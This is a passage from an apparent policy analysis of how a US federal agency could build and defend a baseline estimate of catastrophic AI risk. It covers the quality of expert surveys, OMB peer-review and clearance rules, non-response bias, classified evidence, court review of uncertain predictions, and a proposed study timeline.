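The NRC now expects a review panel to follow its most demanding earthquake studies from the beginning. EPA's reviewers received a finished draft, when it was too late to add a skeptic to the experts consulted. An agency that studies AI risk should use the NRC's approach, because the choice of experts could change the average estimate more than any later calculation.

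### How the AI evidence compares

The table applies the federal standards to the main studies an agency might use. "None apparent" means that no journal or formal outside review seems to have been published.

| Evidence | Published data | Documented method | Peer review | Independence | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Results by question | Yes | Journal | Broad invitation list, but 85% did not take part | Spread of answers |
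| Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study | Averages by risk | Yes | None apparent | Some experts nominated themselves | Intervals that omit shared errors |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | Forecasts by group | Yes | Journal | 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup | Spread of forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | Medians | Yes | None apparent | Mixed professions; institute chose the members | No spread in the summary |
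| Murray and colleagues' risk model | Method and test results | Yes | None apparent | AI-simulated experts in the test | Full distribution, but not rare extremes |
| Active Site trial | Success rates by group | Yes | None apparent | Judges did not know who had used AI | Wide 95% interval |
| Guy Carpenter's cyber loss curves | Selected points | Partly; models are proprietary | None apparent | Company sells reinsurance services | Three models compared |
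| AI Incident Database | Individual incidents | Yes | Editors check reports | Depends on news coverage | No estimate of missed incidents |

Journals have reviewed only the two oldest forecasting studies, which are also the most out of date. Under OMB's guidelines, results that pass formal, independent peer review are presumed objective, but a critic can rebut that presumption. OMB rejected the idea that journal review is always enough, citing a paper in *Science* whose author had falsified the results. Journal review also would not establish that a 2022 forecast suits a rule that starts in 2028.

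The 2026 panel is more current, but the agency would still need the panelists' individual answers. The laboratory trial has the strongest design in the table, although it measures only one step toward one kind of catastrophe. Missing data are the easiest of these gaps to fix because the agency can ask for them, whereas it cannot make a self-selected panel representative once the survey is done.

### Rules for an agency's own study

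The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people outside the federal government the same questions. The agency must invite public comment for 60 days and then for another 30 while OMB considers the request. The process commonly takes six to nine months. An agency that hires a contractor to ask the questions still needs approval, because it is sponsoring them.

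The simplest way to fill gaps in the baseline would be to ask the Forecasting Research Institute to put a question about 2037 to its more than 300 experts, but the agency would probably need clearance to do so. If the institute chose to ask the question itself, the agency could use the published answer without clearance. The agency could also question a panel of nine outside experts without clearance, because a panel that size falls below the threshold.

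OMB's 2006 standards for statistical surveys require agencies to plan an analysis of non-response bias if they expect a response rate below 80 percent. The bias in an average is:

bias = (1 − *R*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)

Here *R* is the response rate, *m*₁ is the average answer among people who responded, and *m*₂ is the average the others would have given. In the AI Impacts survey, *R* was 15 percent and *m*₁ was 16.2 percent. If the researchers who did not respond would have averaged 8 percent, the bias is about 7 percentage points and the true average is 9.2 percent. With an 80 percent response rate, the same difference in opinion would cause a bias of 1.6 points.

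This formula suits a survey meant to represent a whole profession. The 12 experts in the EPA study were not a random sample, and a high response rate would not have made them one. An agency that uses a small panel should present the results as those experts' judgments, not as the view of the field.

A panel may also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a charter, balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings. The act generally covers groups that an agency sets up or manages in order to get collective advice, but not meetings at which people give only their individual views. EPA's interviews fit that exception better than a panel that votes on one recommended probability would. A contractor's panel may also be exempt. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the act did not apply to a contractor's peer-review panel on benzene, because EPA had neither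 established the panel nor managed it closely enough.

### Secret and proprietary evidence

Some of the most relevant evidence may never become public. Developers keep many safety tests confidential, insurers license their loss models, intelligence agencies classify what they know about attackers, and biologists withhold details that could help someone make a weapon.

OMB's guidelines do not require an agency to reveal trade secrets or private data. If the public cannot see the evidence, the agency must run especially rigorous checks and still disclose its sources, methods and assumptions. It can also let a qualified outsider repeat the analysis under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers for the Health Effects Institute repeated two major studies of air pollution and deaths this way, using the private medical data behind them. Vought recommends "tiered access", in which the public gets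 a less detailed version of the data and approved researchers see more detail.

The agency has more freedom in national security matters. The bulletin exempts some security information from peer review when review would interfere with secrecy or speed, and an agency head can decide how far the Gold Standard Science order applies to security functions. An agency that used these exemptions for its entire baseline would have trouble persuading anyone outside the government to accept it.

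A better approach is to calculate the baseline twice, once from public evidence alone and once with the classified evidence added. If the public evidence supports 1 in 1,000 and the classified evidence raises it to 3 in 1,000, the frontier rule passes either way, and the agency can rely on the public figure. If the public evidence supports only 1 in 2,000, the rule depends on evidence that commenters can't examine. The D.C. Circuit objected to that kind of rulemaking in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), where EPA had not disclosed test data in time for comment.

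### How courts review an uncertain prediction

A developer probably cannot sue over a violation of the Information Quality Act alone. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. The peer-review bulletin also disclaims any enforceable rights. The developer can instead challenge the rule as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, and use a skipped peer review or hidden data as evidence. *American Equity* showed that a court can examine an economic analysis an agency relied on, even if the agency says it did not have to do one.

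Courts give agencies considerable room on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The assumption was uncertain because no permanent storage site existed. The Court accepted it partly because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose. It wrote that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

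Courts do not always defer to an agency's projections. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit rejected the National Marine Fisheries Service's use of a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that, according to the White House, the Service believed was "very likely" wrong. The case arose under the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to determine what is likely to happen, so the ruling does not prohibit worst-case scenarios in every analysis. But it suggests that a court would be skeptical if the frontier agency chose the highest forecast as a precaution and called it the baseline.

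An agency that chose not to regulate would still face this problem. When the government dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in 1981, it argued that it could not be sure people would use the belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing uncertainty and must explain how the evidence supports its choice. An agency that repealed a frontier AI rule because nobody knows the risk would also have to give that explanation.

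Under these cases, an agency is in a stronger position if it publishes several estimates, explains why it prefers one, and says what would change that preference. A single precise probability would be easier to attack because the agency would have to defend its precision as well as its size.

### A workable procedure

The agency could do the work in the order below. The times are rough estimates unless they come from a legal deadline or a past study.

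| Step | Time | Guide to the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the endpoints and no-rule baselines, and post a peer-review plan | 2 months | Estimate |
| 2. Collect individual answers from existing studies, choose reviewers, and write and test new questions | 4 months | EPA spent about 15 months on its questions |
| 3. Get clearance, if ten or more outsiders will answer | 6 to 9 months | Usual time for clearance |
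| 4. Hold workshops and interviews | 6 months | EPA's took from January to June 2006 |
| 5. Calculate the baselines and prepare the data and code for release | 2 months | Estimate |
| 6. Complete peer review and publish a response | 3 months | EPA's reviewers had less than three weeks with the draft |
| 7. Submit the analysis to OIRA | 3 months | Normal limit of 90 days |

With no more than nine outside experts, these steps take about 20 months. An agency that began in January 2027 would finish around the end of August 2028. Clearance for a larger panel would delay completion to between March and June 2029. Either way, the agency would finish after the 2028 to 2037 analysis period begins, so it would have to move that period or do less new research.

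The agency could save time by interviewing experts only about the weakest input, the chance of a $100 billion US loss. Nine experts could estimate that chance with and without the rule, in interviews much shorter than eight hours. The agency could also repeat the last laboratory trial with novices while the interviews take place, for about $1.9 million, which is what that trial cost.

New evidence may change the baseline after the agency proposes the rule. Vought's memorandum calls for a second peer review if influential information changes significantly after the first. The agency should define "significantly" in its original plan. For the frontier rule, a sensible definition would be any change that moves the baseline across 0.6 in 1,000, where the rule's benefits equal its costs.
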